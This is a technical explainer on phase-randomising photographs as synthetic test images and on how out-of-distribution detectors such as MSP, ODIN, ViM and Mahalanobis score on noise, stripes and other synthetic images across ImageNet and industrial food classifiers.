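The easiest way to get suitable angles is to take them from a noise image. The program draws greyscale noise of the same size as the photograph, transforms it and uses its phases as $\theta(f)$, setting the phase at zero frequency to 0°. The noise image is real-valued, so its phases already have the right symmetry.

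Multiplying the photograph's transform by the noise's whole transform, including its amplitudes, produces a different kind of image. Moisan, Desolneux and Ronsin (2012), in *Représentation parcimonieuse des textures à phase aléatoire*, give formulas for both kinds and call this one a Gaussian texture. Its power spectrum matches the photograph's only on average, because the noise randomly strengthens or weakens each wave. Galerne, Gousseau and Morel, in *Random phase textures*, found that the two methods produce textures that look alike, so a programmer is unlikely to notice the mistake by eye.

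Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) may also have misdescribed their method in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, where they say that they added "the same phase noise" to both members of each symmetric pair. Doing exactly that would give complex pixel values. Keeping only the real part would multiply each amplitude by $\cos\theta(f)$, and shifts smaller than 90° would leave every phase unchanged. The wording is probably just loose, since they explain that the aim was to make the imaginary parts cancel. That requires shifts of opposite sign for the two members of each pair.

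### A four-pixel example

A row of four pixels with the values (4, 0, 0, 0), on a scale from 0 (black) to 4 (white), has the Fourier transform (4, 4, 4, 4), so all its waves have the same strength and a phase of 0°. They all peak at the first pixel and cancel out at the other three.

The second and fourth entries are partners. Rotating the second by 90° and the fourth by −90° gives (4, 4i, 4, −4i), and inverting this gives (2, −2, 2, 2). The bright pixel is gone, but several totals are unchanged. The last column shows the result after the program replaces the impossible value −2 with 0.

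| | Original (4, 0, 0, 0) | New phases (2, −2, 2, 2) | After clipping (2, 0, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Sum of squares | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Variance | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Sum of products, one pixel apart | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Sum of products, two pixels apart | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Amplitudes | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6, 2, 2, 2 |

In the table's products, the row wraps around, so the last pixel is next to the first. The sums of these products are the circular autocorrelation.

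The totals match because they depend only on the amplitudes. The mean is $F(0)/N$, and the sum of squares is the total power divided by $N$, so the variance cannot change either. The circular autocorrelation at a distance $d$ is

$$\sum_n x_n x_{n+d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_f |F(f)|^2\, e^{2\pi i f\cdot d}$$

which also contains no phases. The ordinary correlation between neighbours, without the ring, can change slightly. In a 224 by 224 image, only 0.4% of the horizontal pairs in the circular version join opposite borders, so the difference is usually small.

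### Keeping the colours together

A colour photograph has one transform per channel. Galerne, Gousseau and Morel (2011), in *Micro-Texture Synthesis by Phase Randomization*, add the same angles to all three, which avoids false colours. The covariance between red and green is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{f\neq 0} F_R(f)\,\overline{F_G(f)}$$

where the bar reverses the sign of the imaginary part. A shared shift multiplies the first factor by $e^{i\theta(f)}$ and the second by $e^{-i\theta(f)}$, and the two cancel. The correlation between the channels therefore stays exactly the same.

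Adding the same angles to every channel's phases is different from replacing every channel's phases with the same new ones. Suppose the left half of a picture is pure red and the right half is pure green, so that red is high wherever green is low. The table shows the results of three methods on this picture before clipping.

| Method | Correlation of red and green | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same angles to each channel | −1 | Bands of red and green |
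| Add different angles to each channel | 0 on average | Bands of red, green, yellow and black |
| Replace all phases with one new set | +1 | Bands of lighter and darker yellow |

It is easy to use the last method by mistake, by taking the phases of a noise image and forgetting to add them to the original image's phases. The mistake does no harm on a greyscale image.

### What disappears

Shifting each wave independently destroys the alignment that produces edges, so shapes disappear. Oppenheim, Lim and colleagues (1979) looked at images that kept only the phases or only the amplitudes of their transform. An image with its original phases and equal amplitudes often resembled a sharpened version of the original with added noise. If the amplitudes were kept and all phases set to zero, the result would be a small bright region on a dark background, because all the waves peak at the same point,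 as in the four-pixel example.

Oppenheim and Lim's review, *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), adds that phase alone can be enough to reconstruct a signal of finite length, except for its overall scale. Amplitudes are poor at identifying a picture partly because they are similar across most photographs.

Phase randomisation also removes information about where the contrast is. In a photograph of a dog on a plain lawn, most of the fine detail is in the fur, and randomisation spreads it evenly over the picture. The overall direction of the detail survives, so a photograph of tall buildings tends to produce vertical and horizontal streaks.

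Phase randomisation also pushes the histogram of pixel values towards a bell curve, because each new value is the sum of thousands of waves with independent phases. A drawing in pure black and white becomes mostly shades of grey. The match is imperfect for an individual photograph, because a few strong, broad waves carry much of its variation. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, cite Thomson's measurements of kurtosis, which is positive when extreme values are more common than in a bell curve. After Thomson evened out the images' power spectra, natural scenes always had positive kurtosis, while their phase-randomised versions had values close to zero.

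### Clipping

After randomisation, pixel values roughly follow a bell curve, so some fall outside the range that an image can store. If a photograph has a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.25, about 5% of its randomised pixels will be below 0 or above 1. Clipping them changes the mean, the variance and the spectrum, as in the four-pixel example.

Wichmann and colleagues avoided most of this clipping by halving the contrast of every photograph first. In the example above, that would cut the share of clipped pixels from 5% to about 0.02%. Geirhos and colleagues report that they clipped 0.038% of pixels in their phase experiment, by about 0.003 on average, which is too little to matter.

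Dark pictures are harder to fix. For example, a white square of 32 by 32 pixels on a black 224 by 224 background has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14. After randomisation, roughly 44% of its values are negative, and setting them to 0 more than triples the mean brightness. Halving the contrast around the picture's mean hardly helps, because the mean is so close to 0. A tester can shift such pictures towards mid-grey, which changes their brightness, or leave them out. Geirhos and colleagues excluded the 5% of photographs that were unusually dark or bright, though their reason was that people find them hard to see on a screen adjusted for the others.

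JPEG compression damages low-contrast images more, because its rounding steps stay the same size when contrast is lowered. When Geirhos and colleagues tested people on low-contrast photographs, accuracy was 2.68 percentage points higher with lossless PNG files than with JPEG files. They used PNG for the phase experiment.

### Restoring the histogram

Schreiber and Schmitz (1996), in *Improved Surrogate Data for Nonlinearity Tests*, devised a method for time series that restores the histogram as well as the spectrum. Applied to a greyscale photograph, it works as follows:

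1. Shuffle the photograph's pixels.
2. Transform the result, replace its amplitudes with the photograph's, keep its phases and invert.
3. Rank the pixels by brightness. Give the darkest one the darkest value in the photograph, the next one the second darkest, and so on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the ranking stops changing.

Step 2 disturbs the histogram and step 3 disturbs the spectrum, but these errors usually shrink with each round. If the program finishes with step 3, the histogram matches the photograph's exactly and the spectrum is close to the photograph's. Nothing needs clipping, because every value comes from the photograph.

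The method can bring edges back, which is a drawback for OOD tests. In a picture that is half black and half white, step 3 turns the brighter half of the pixels white and the rest black, producing sharp-edged patches in much the same way as random blobs are made. For such pictures, a tester has to choose between keeping the original histogram and producing an image without edges. In colour images, ranking each channel separately also does not restore the joint colour histogram.

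### The borders of the image

The discrete Fourier transform treats an image as one tile in an endless repeating pattern. In a landscape photo, the dark ground at the bottom of one tile meets the bright sky at the top of the next along a straight line. The waves needed to represent such jumps between opposite edges appear in the spectrum as a cross of high power along the horizontal and vertical axes.

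In the original photograph, these waves line up at the border and the jump isn't visible. Randomising their phases moves them into the picture, and Galerne and colleagues describe the result as strong horizontal and vertical waves. A detector might reject such an image because of this pattern, which comes from the method and not from the photograph.

Moisan's *Periodic plus smooth image decomposition* solves the problem by splitting the image $u$ into $u = p + s$. The smooth part $s$ absorbs most of the jump at the borders and changes gradually everywhere else. The periodic part $p$ usually looks very similar to the photograph, but its opposite borders fit together. Moisan chooses the split that minimises the squared jumps across the borders of $p$ plus the squared differences between neighbouring pixels in $s$, with the mean of $s$ fixed at 0.

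The calculation is short. Let $v$ be an image that is zero except at the borders, where it records the difference between each pixel and the one on the opposite side. For an image of $M$ by $N$ pixels, the transform of the smooth part is

$$\hat{s}(q,r) = \frac{\hat{v}(q,r)}{2\cos(2\pi q/M) + 2\cos(2\pi r/N) - 4}$$

with $\hat{s}(0,0) = 0$. Inverting this gives $s$, and subtracting $s$ from the photograph gives $p$. The program then randomises the phases of $p$.

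The split also removes gradual changes in brightness. Suppose every row of a 224-pixel-wide image rises by one unit per pixel, from 0 to 223. In $p$, the jump between the last pixel and the first is just under 1 unit instead of 223, and the slope inside the image is 1/224 of a unit per pixel instead of 1. Nearly the whole gradient ends up in $s$, and $p$ is almost plain grey. For a photograph that is mostly clear sky, the randomised image may therefore have much less contrast than the original. The randomised image has the same amplitude spectrum as $p$, so $p$ with its original phases is a fairer comparison than the untouched photograph.

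Older remedies have larger side effects. Fading the picture out towards its borders discards the content near them. Adding mirror images makes the borders match but also makes the spectrum symmetrical, so a left-slanting texture becomes a mixture of left and right slants.

### Partial phase noise

A program can also shift the phases by less than a full half-turn. It draws each angle uniformly between $-w$ and $w$, where $w = 0°$ leaves the photograph alone and $w = 180°$ randomises it completely. The expected correlation between the new image and the original is the average cosine of the angle:

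$$\frac{1}{2w}\int_{-w}^{w}\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{\sin w}{w}$$

with $w$ in radians. The new image behaves like a faded copy of the photograph plus noise with the same spectrum, and the square of the correlation is the faded copy's share of the variance.

| Phase noise | Expected correlation with the original | Share of variance from the faded copy | Wichmann and colleagues' cosine rule |
|---|---|---|---|
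| 0° | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| ±30° | 0.95 | 91% | 0.97 |
| ±60° | 0.83 | 68% | 0.87 |
| ±90° | 0.64 | 41% | 0.71 |
| ±120° | 0.41 | 17% | 0.50 |
| ±150° | 0.19 | 4% | 0.26 |
| ±180° | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

The last column is the cosine of the average shift, which Wichmann and colleagues use to estimate how much phase noise weakens the contrast of edges. The estimate is slightly too high in the middle of the range because it averages the shifts before taking the cosine, instead of averaging their cosines.

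Phase noise keeps the contrast of the whole image constant at every noise level. Averaging a photograph with its phase-randomised version lowers the contrast, since an equal mix of two uncorrelated images has only half the variance of either. Wichmann and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study of monkeys that found a V-shaped response as images became more coherent, and that pattern may have been an artefact of how the images were degraded.

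*Models Out of Line* (2022) uses a related method, which gradually moves the phases of one photograph towards those of a second and tracks how smoothly a classifier's predictions change. The first photograph's content disappears along the way, but the final image should look like the second photograph because it has that photograph's phases. The method is therefore a poor source of meaningless images.

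### How well people recognise phase-distorted photographs

Wichmann and colleagues showed people two photographs with the same amount of phase noise side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal. Guessing would give 50% correct. Thirteen people saw colour photographs and thirteen saw black-and-white ones, with 50 trials per person at each noise level.

Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to ±90° and was still above 75% at ±120°, where the faded copy accounts for only about a sixth of the variance. Colour raised accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. With fully random phases, accuracy was barely above chance. Wichmann and colleagues suggest that the participants, who received feedback, learned to use the remaining direction of the streaks.

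A second experiment tested whether the loss of contrast alone could explain the errors. People did better on the same photographs with lower contrast and normal phases than with the supposedly equivalent phase noise. The cosine rule exaggerates this gap somewhat because it overestimates the equivalent contrast, giving 50% at ±120° when the exact average is 41%. But accuracy was above 75% at any contrast over 25%, so correcting the overestimate is unlikely to remove the gap.

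As with animals, people have trouble naming the type of scene once its phases are random, according to evidence cited by Loschky and Larson (2008) in *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*. They also cite a small effect in the other direction, in which people categorised a scene 15 to 18 milliseconds faster after briefly seeing a phase-randomised scene, the same gain as after seeing the normal version. *The relation of phase noise and luminance contrast to overt attention* describes an eye-movement experiment in which viewers' judgements of whether a picture showed a natural outdoor scene depended on phase noise in a highly nonlinear way.

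Given these results, partial phase noise is unsuitable as a pass-or-fail OOD test, because many animals are still recognisable at a glance even at ±120°. Only complete randomisation reliably hides objects, although it does not hide everything in the image.

### Textures that survive

Galerne and colleagues use phase randomisation to make textures. They took samples of pebbles, wet sand and waves from a landscape photograph and produced new versions that observers usually consider equivalent to the originals. Many samples of fabric, wood, painted surfaces and walls also kept their appearance after randomisation. The researchers call such patterns micro-textures.

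Micro-textures look much the same after phase randomisation because their phases are already close to random. An image of sand seen from a distance, for example, is the sum of many small grains in random positions, so its waves are not aligned before randomisation either.

The method fails on textures whose parts have definite shapes or positions, such as cracked bark, knots in wood and visible leaves. It also fails on strictly periodic patterns, and on samples whose texture runs in different directions in different areas, because it blends those directions together. It preserves the appearance of roof tiles photographed from far away, but not at close range.

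This is a problem for ImageNet classifiers because "velvet" and "wool" are ImageNet classes. A phase-randomised close-up of wool may still look like wool, and a detector could reasonably accept it. "Honeycomb" is less of a risk because its cells have edges and a regular layout. A tester can leave out photographs from texture classes or ask people to check the results. Photographs that are mostly sand, water or grass cause less trouble if those materials are not classes, although they may still suggest "seashore".

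### People and networks

Geirhos and colleagues compared six people with three networks, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. People and networks assigned each greyscale photograph to one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would give 6.25% accuracy. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limits further processing in the brain. Each person judged 1,120 photographs, 160 at each of the seven noise levels in the table above.

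People were slightly more accurate than the networks under phase noise. Their lead was larger for several other distortions, including blur and added pixel noise. The errors differed more than the accuracy did. People spread their answers over all 16 categories, while ResNet-152 almost always answered "dog" or "bird" when phase noise was strong.

Part of this preference could come from the scoring, because Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the classes in a category, and ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds and dozens of kinds of bird. A network that spread its probability evenly over all classes would therefore classify every image as "dog". Geirhos and colleagues report that the number of classes does not fully explain the preferences, which also change with the distortion. For example, the same network classified nearly all images with strong pixel noise as "bottle".

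Networks trained on phase-distorted photographs far outperformed people on that distortion. That training did not generally help with other distortions and sometimes made results worse.

Newer networks have closed much of the gap without such training. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, twelve of them adapted from the earlier experiments. The best models matched or exceeded people on most sets. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images had a higher average accuracy than people, and the size of the training set mattered more than the network's design. The models still made different mistakes from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark with harsher distortions such as mosaics and glitches, also found that the best recent models matched or slightly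 surpassed the best human participants on most distortions, while older ResNets did much worse.

These studies use "out-of-distribution" for distorted photographs that still have a correct label, so a network scores well by recognising them. An OOD detector needs to reject fully randomised images, and better recognition of partly randomised photographs does not show that a network will do this.

### Evidence about detectors

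OOD research rarely uses phase-randomised photographs. They are not among the 17 unit tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues, nor among the synthetic types that Krumpl and colleagues took from earlier papers. Published FPR95 or AUROC figures for them are hard to find, so the evidence on how detectors would respond to them is indirect.

The most relevant measurement comes from the 2018 experiments, in which Geirhos and colleagues calculated the entropy of each network's probabilities over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability widely. It generally rose as the distortions got stronger. With pixel noise, however, it fell again at some of the highest levels, so the networks became more certain as the images got worse. Geirhos and colleagues report no such reversal for phase noise, which suggests that MSP would tend to be lower on phase-randomised photographs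 than on intact ones. But an average doesn't show how many images would pass a threshold, and ResNet-152 was consistently more confident than the other two networks.

Other results suggest a greater risk of confident errors. In *Amplitude-Phase Recombination*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) combined the phases of a revolver photograph with the amplitudes of a jigsaw puzzle. People still saw a revolver, but a convolutional network classified the image as a jigsaw puzzle. When they swapped the amplitudes of CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, the network's predictions also swapped, and those for the house numbers remained confident. Chen and colleagues conclude that overconfidence on OOD images may come from networks relying too much on amplitudes.

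Phase randomisation shifted ResNet-152's answers to "dog" and "bird", which suggests that amplitudes do not largely determine a network's answers, at least for large photographs. If they did, the answers would have stayed mostly the same. Chen and colleagues also show only a small selection of examples, and their mixed images have the phases of a real picture, which produce edges that random phases would not. Their explanation may apply better to small images and to networks that depend heavily on fine texture.

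The amplitudes still carry some information about content. Wichmann and colleagues cite work by Torralba and Oliva in which a simple program distinguished natural from artificial scenes with 80% accuracy, using only three numbers derived from the amplitude spectrum, and more complex programs reached up to 94%. People apparently make little use of this information, but a network could use it.

The clearest evidence that a detector score can barely depend on phase comes from Glow, a generative model that estimates how probable an image is under its training data. That estimate can be used as an OOD score. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (2020) describes an experiment that used a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and swapped amplitudes and phases between CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers. The mixed images' scores had a rank correlation above 0.8 with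 the scores of the images that supplied the amplitudes, but below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases, even though the mixed images looked much more like the latter. A phase-randomised photograph keeps all of its original amplitudes, so this model might score it about as highly as the original. Random phases could still change the score in ways that phases from another image do not, because they remove the edges altogether.

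## How classifiers and detectors score on these images

The same detector can reject nearly all noise images when used with one classifier and accept nearly all of them when used with another. Liang and colleagues tested two convolutional networks, DenseNet and Wide ResNet, on 10,000 images of uniform noise and 10,000 of clipped Gaussian noise. They compared MSP with their detector, ODIN, which changes MSP in two ways.

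Before computing the score, ODIN moves each pixel value by a tiny amount in whichever direction raises the top probability. This tends to help ID images more than OOD images. ODIN also divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, which gives the score

$$S_T = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} e^{-(o_{\max}-o_j)/T}} \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}(o_{\max}-o_j)}$$

When $T$ is large, the approximation holds, and the ranking of images depends on the top logit's average lead over all the other classes. MSP depends mostly on the top logit's lead over the classes with the next-highest logits. Suppose a photograph has logits of 12, 10 and 0 and a noise image has logits of 3, 0 and 0. MSP is higher for the noise, at 91% against 88%. At a temperature of 1,000, the photograph scores slightly higher, at 33.49% against 33.40%, because its top logit has an average lead of 7, compared with 3 for the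 noise.

The table gives FPR95, the share of noise images wrongly accepted.

| Network | Training data | Uniform, MSP | Uniform, ODIN | Gaussian, MSP | Gaussian, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 23.5% | 0.0% | 12.3% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.3% | 0.5% | 95.4% | 0.2% |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 98.2% | 0.1% | 99.2% | 1.0% |

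With MSP, Wide ResNet had the lower error on noise of the two networks when trained on CIFAR-10 and the higher error when trained on CIFAR-100. This difference did not appear on a set of shrunken scene photographs, where the two networks' error rates were 34% and 35% after training on CIFAR-10, and 83% and 82% after training on CIFAR-100. Noise was easier to reject than all five photograph sets for the CIFAR-10 networks, but harder than all five for the CIFAR-100 networks.

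ODIN's results are excellent, but Liang and colleagues tuned it on the same kind of noise they tested it on. For each OOD set, they chose the temperature and the size of the pixel adjustment using 1,000 images held out from that set. They report that the choice of tuning images appears to matter little.

### The unit-test protocol

Bitterwolf and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 26 publicly available ImageNet classifiers and eleven detector scores. Some of the classifiers were trained only on ImageNet-1K. Others were first trained on a larger collection, most commonly ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes.

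Each of their 17 unit tests has 400 images. Nine tests use pixel noise, pixel permutation, smoothed noise or blobs. The other eight use plain colours and stripes:

- **Black** and **white**: every pixel has the same extreme value.
- **Grey**: each image has one random brightness.
- **Monochrome**: each image has one random colour.
- **Tricolour**: three equal stripes, vertical or horizontal, each with a random colour.
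- **Primary tricolour**: the same, but every red, green and blue value is either 0 or 1.
- **Horizontal stripes** and **vertical stripes**: between 4 and 20 stripes with random colours.

Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of tests a detector fails, which should be zero for a strong detector. A detector fails a test if its FPR95 is above 10%, a limit they suggest but others can change.

An average over the 17 tests would hide the kind of failure they are meant to find. A detector that accepted every black image and rejected every image in the other 16 tests would have a low average FPR95 of 5.9%, but it would accept the picture every time something covered the lens. The average would also have no clear meaning, because nobody knows how often each type of image will turn up in use.

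Counting failures also has drawbacks. With EfficientNetV2 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, MSP accepted 41 of 400 smooth-noise images and failed that test, while the energy score accepted 40 of 400 blob images and passed. The tests also overlap, so a single weakness on plain images can count as four failures. The count is therefore best read alongside the individual error rates.

Some of those rates are based on fewer distinct images than they appear to be. The 400 black files differ only in size and format and become identical once the software resizes them for the network, so the result for black can only be 0% or 100%. The same is true of white. The grey test contains at most 256 different shades.

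### Results on plain colours and stripes

ViM, the Mahalanobis score and relative Mahalanobis each failed several of these tests with at least 21 of the 26 classifiers, whereas cosine similarity failed several with only 7. Relative Mahalanobis is a variant of the Mahalanobis score that subtracts the distance to the mean of all training images from the distance to the nearest class mean.

The table shows FPR95 for a vision transformer (ViT) and for ConvNeXt with and without extra pretraining. With the ViT, the other three scores accepted at most 0.5% of the images of any type in the table.

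| Classifier | Score | Black | White | Grey | Mono-chrome | Horizontal stripes | Binary noise | Smooth noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet-21K | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, no extra pretraining | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60.5% | 0% | 0.8% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% | 24.5% |
| | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 100% | 27.5% |
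| | Cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-21K | MSP | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13.5% | 0% | 2.2% |
| | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0% | 41.2% | 0% |
| | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| | Cosine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On a ConvNeXt without extra pretraining, ViM accepted all of the binary noise and MSP accepted none. The energy part of ViM's score may explain this, because many weak responses can together raise it more than a single strong one does. If all 1,000 classes have a logit of 3, the energy score is 3 + log 1,000, or 9.9, and MSP is 0.1%. A photograph with one logit of 9 and 999 logits of 0 has a lower energy score, 9.1, but an MSP of 89%.

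This doesn't explain why the Mahalanobis score, which doesn't use logits, accepted the same images. It may have accepted them because their feature vectors are short. Suppose a class mean is at (3, 0) and the features vary equally in both directions. A photograph at (6, 0) is 3 units from the mean and points in the same direction. A meaningless image at (0.5, 0.5) is about 2.5 units from the mean but points 45° away from it. The Mahalanobis score therefore treats the meaningless image as closer to the class, while cosine similarity favours the photograph. This explanation fits the ConvNeXt results, but confirming it would require comparing the actual feature lengths.

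Tests that look redundant can still be useful. With ViM, the pretrained ConvNeXt accepted every grey image but only 2 of the 400 images in random colours. The monochrome test uses random colours, which rarely have nearly equal red, green and blue values, so it almost never includes a grey image. A tester who relied on that test alone would have missed the failure on grey images, which a blacked-out camera could trigger.

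Horizontal stripes were the main weakness of MSP in this table. Two versions of the vision transformer DeiT3, both without extra pretraining, had the same weakness. They accepted 34.8% and 57.5% of horizontal stripes but only 0.5% of vertical ones. This may be because photographs often contain horizontal layers, such as sky above sea above sand. But EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network pretrained on JFT-300M, showed the opposite pattern, accepting 0% of horizontal stripes and 9.5% of vertical ones.

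### Results on noise, permutations and blobs

No recipe was consistently the easiest or hardest. The next table gives FPR95 for eight combinations of classifier and score. The BiT-m and EfficientNetV2 models are convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The DeiT3 and ViT models have no extra pretraining.

| Classifier and score | Gaussian noise | Binary noise | Pixel permutation | Smoothed permutation | Smooth noise | Blobs |
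|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-m, MSP | 48.2% | 51.7% | 81.0% | 93.0% | 41.5% | 5.0% |
| BiT-m, Mahalanobis | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeiT3, MSP | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| DeiT3, Mahalanobis | 99.2% | 99.8% | 6.8% | 46.8% | 6.2% | 66.5% |
| DeiT3, energy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| EfficientNetV2, energy | 11.0% | 0.0% | 27.0% | 57.0% | 9.2% | 10.0% |
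| EfficientNetV2, energy with ReAct | 91.5% | 99.5% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| ViT, ViM | 74.5% | 12.2% | 27.5% | 2.2% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The pattern found with ConvNeXt reverses with BiT-m, where MSP failed 11 of the 17 tests and Mahalanobis and ViM failed none. Choosing a detector score, even a well-known one, is therefore risky without testing it on the classifier in use.

With DeiT3, the Mahalanobis score accepted nearly all pixel noise but only 6.8% of photographs with shuffled pixels. Neighbouring pixels are uncorrelated in both, so the difference must come from the pixels' colours and contrast. With the same score, a version of DeiT3 with a smaller input size failed 16 of the 17 tests and passed only pixel permutation, with an error rate of 2.8%.

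The ViT results also depend on the distribution from which pixel values are drawn, which is the only difference between uniform and binary noise. With ViM, the network accepted 94.8% of uniform noise images and 12.2% of binary noise images. A tester who used only binary noise would have missed the almost total failure on uniform noise.

MSP performed particularly badly on smoothed permutations with some networks. Wide blurs make many of these images nearly plain, but plainness alone is unlikely to explain the errors, and the faint mottling probably matters. With BiT-m, MSP accepted 93% of the smoothed permutations, but only 13.5% of the monochrome images and none of the grey ones. With the pretrained EfficientNetV2, it accepted 52.2% of the smoothed permutations and 0.5% of the monochrome images.

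ReAct is a method for improving other scores. It caps each feature at a limit that about 1% of the values from training images exceed, then computes the energy score. With EfficientNetV2, this raised the number of failed unit tests from 4 to 14. As the extra failures would predict, detection also got worse on photographs, with the average FPR95 on NINCO, the hand-checked OOD set, rising from 54.1% to 89.8%.

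The DeiT3 in the table is a counterexample, because with the energy score it passed all 17 tests but accepted 87.6% of NINCO images on average, compared with 67.3% with MSP. Conversely, relative Mahalanobis was among the best scores on NINCO for most classifiers, even though it often failed on synthetic images.

### Classifiers of industrial food images

Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors on 25 types of synthetic image, with 500 images of each type. They trained 24 classifiers on photographs from an industrial sorting machine, with three training runs for each combination of four sets of food classes and two network designs. The sets ranged from 7 to 324 classes. The designs were ResNet18, a small convolutional network, and a compact transformer.

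The table gives the results for ten detectors, averaged over the classifiers. FPR99 is the error rate when the threshold accepts 99% of ID images. The last column gives FPR95 on unrelated photographs from ImageNet and three other public datasets.

| Detector | Synthetic images, FPR95 | Synthetic images, FPR99 | Unrelated photographs, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gram matrices | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
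| ATS | 13.1% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| ViM | 14.1% | 23.9% | 15.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 20.3% | 35.1% | 18.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 23.7% | 32.5% | 20.4% |
| ODIN | 29.0% | 39.5% | 27.3% |
| SCALE | 53.0% | 69.4% | 52.7% |
| Energy | 53.8% | 68.9% | 55.5% |
| MSP | 62.4% | 79.7% | 57.2% |
| RankFeat | 93.8% | 97.2% | 92.6% |

The Gram-matrix detector did best by a wide margin, probably because it compares textures at several layers of the network. ATS also uses intermediate layers, to set a separate temperature for each image. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from an image's features to those of similar training images.

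Newer methods had no general advantage. SCALE (2024) rescales the features before computing the energy score, and its results were almost the same as with energy alone. RankFeat (2022) removes the strongest single pattern from the features. Its AUROC on synthetic images was 36%, so a meaningless image usually scored higher than a photograph of food the classifier had trained on.

ODIN accepted 29% of the synthetic images, far more than in its original tests on noise. Krumpl and colleagues tuned it on photographs of non-food objects instead of on the synthetic images. This may have contributed to the higher rate, but the networks, the training data and most of the test images also differed from those in the original tests.

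### What the synthetic average combines

These averages cover very different images. Most types follow Bitterwolf and colleagues' methods, but others are plain red, green or blue, and one consists of food photographs with swapped colour channels. Accepting these photographs could arguably be correct, because the food is still recognisable.

Another type of image shows a random shape, such as a triangle or an ellipse, on a blue background. The recipe shifts the shape's colour towards red and away from blue, making it yellowish or brownish, so the image crudely imitates a food item in front of the sorting machine's blue backlight. These images are a harder test for the classifiers than static, and for a different reason.

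The channel swaps cannot explain MSP's poor result. Each type contributes only 4% of the average, so even if MSP accepted every channel-swapped image, its error rate on the other 24 types would still average 60.8%. The Gram-matrix detector had the best result, an average error rate of 0.44% over the 25 types. This means it accepted at most 11% of any single type, so it rejected at least 89% of the channel-swapped photographs. Rejecting them is useful if discoloured almonds are waste, but it also means that a detector can score almost perfectly on this set without separating meaningless images from meaningful ones.

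A low average can also include a complete failure on one type of image. ViM's 14.1% is what it would score by accepting every image of three and a half types and rejecting all the others. The pretrained ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis score accepted all of Bitterwolf and colleagues' black, white and grey images, but it would also average about 14% if it rejected everything in eight more tests. ViM's average therefore does not show whether the food classifiers avoided the failures on plain images so common with ImageNet classifiers.

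Results for individual detectors also varied widely between classifiers. The standard deviation for Mahalanobis was 33 percentage points, more than its average error rate of 23.7%, so it must have worked well with some classifiers and failed badly with others. The standard deviation for Gram matrices was 0.6 points.

### Why the two studies rank detectors differently

On ImageNet classifiers, MSP usually passed most of the tests, while ViM and Mahalanobis often failed several. On food classifiers, ViM and Mahalanobis had much lower error rates than MSP. Differences in how the studies summarise their results could explain part of the improvement in ViM and Mahalanobis, since an average can hide a few total failures. They cannot explain MSP's poor results on food classifiers, because its average error rate was 62.4% there but below 3% with the pretrained ConvNeXt on Bitterwolf and colleagues'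 tests.

Krumpl and colleagues used the seven almond classes to test whether pretraining and network design matter. The table gives FPR95 on the synthetic images, averaged over three training runs. ConvNeXt-P and ConvNeXt-T are small versions of ConvNeXt, and ImageNet-12K is a subset of ImageNet-21K.

| Classifier | Pretraining | MSP | ViM | Gram matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-P | None | 85.1% | 27.1% | 0.0% |
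| ConvNeXt-P | ImageNet-1K | 35.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | ImageNet-12K | 35.5% | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| ViT-S | ImageNet-21K | 70.7% | 23.6% | 1.6% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21K | 86.0% | 15.8% | 2.6% |

The first two rows compare the same design with and without pretraining. Pretraining more than halved the error rates of both MSP and ViM, but ViM's remained much lower. ViM's error rate also stayed below MSP's when the design changed from ConvNeXt to a transformer, so neither pretraining nor design is enough to explain the reversal.

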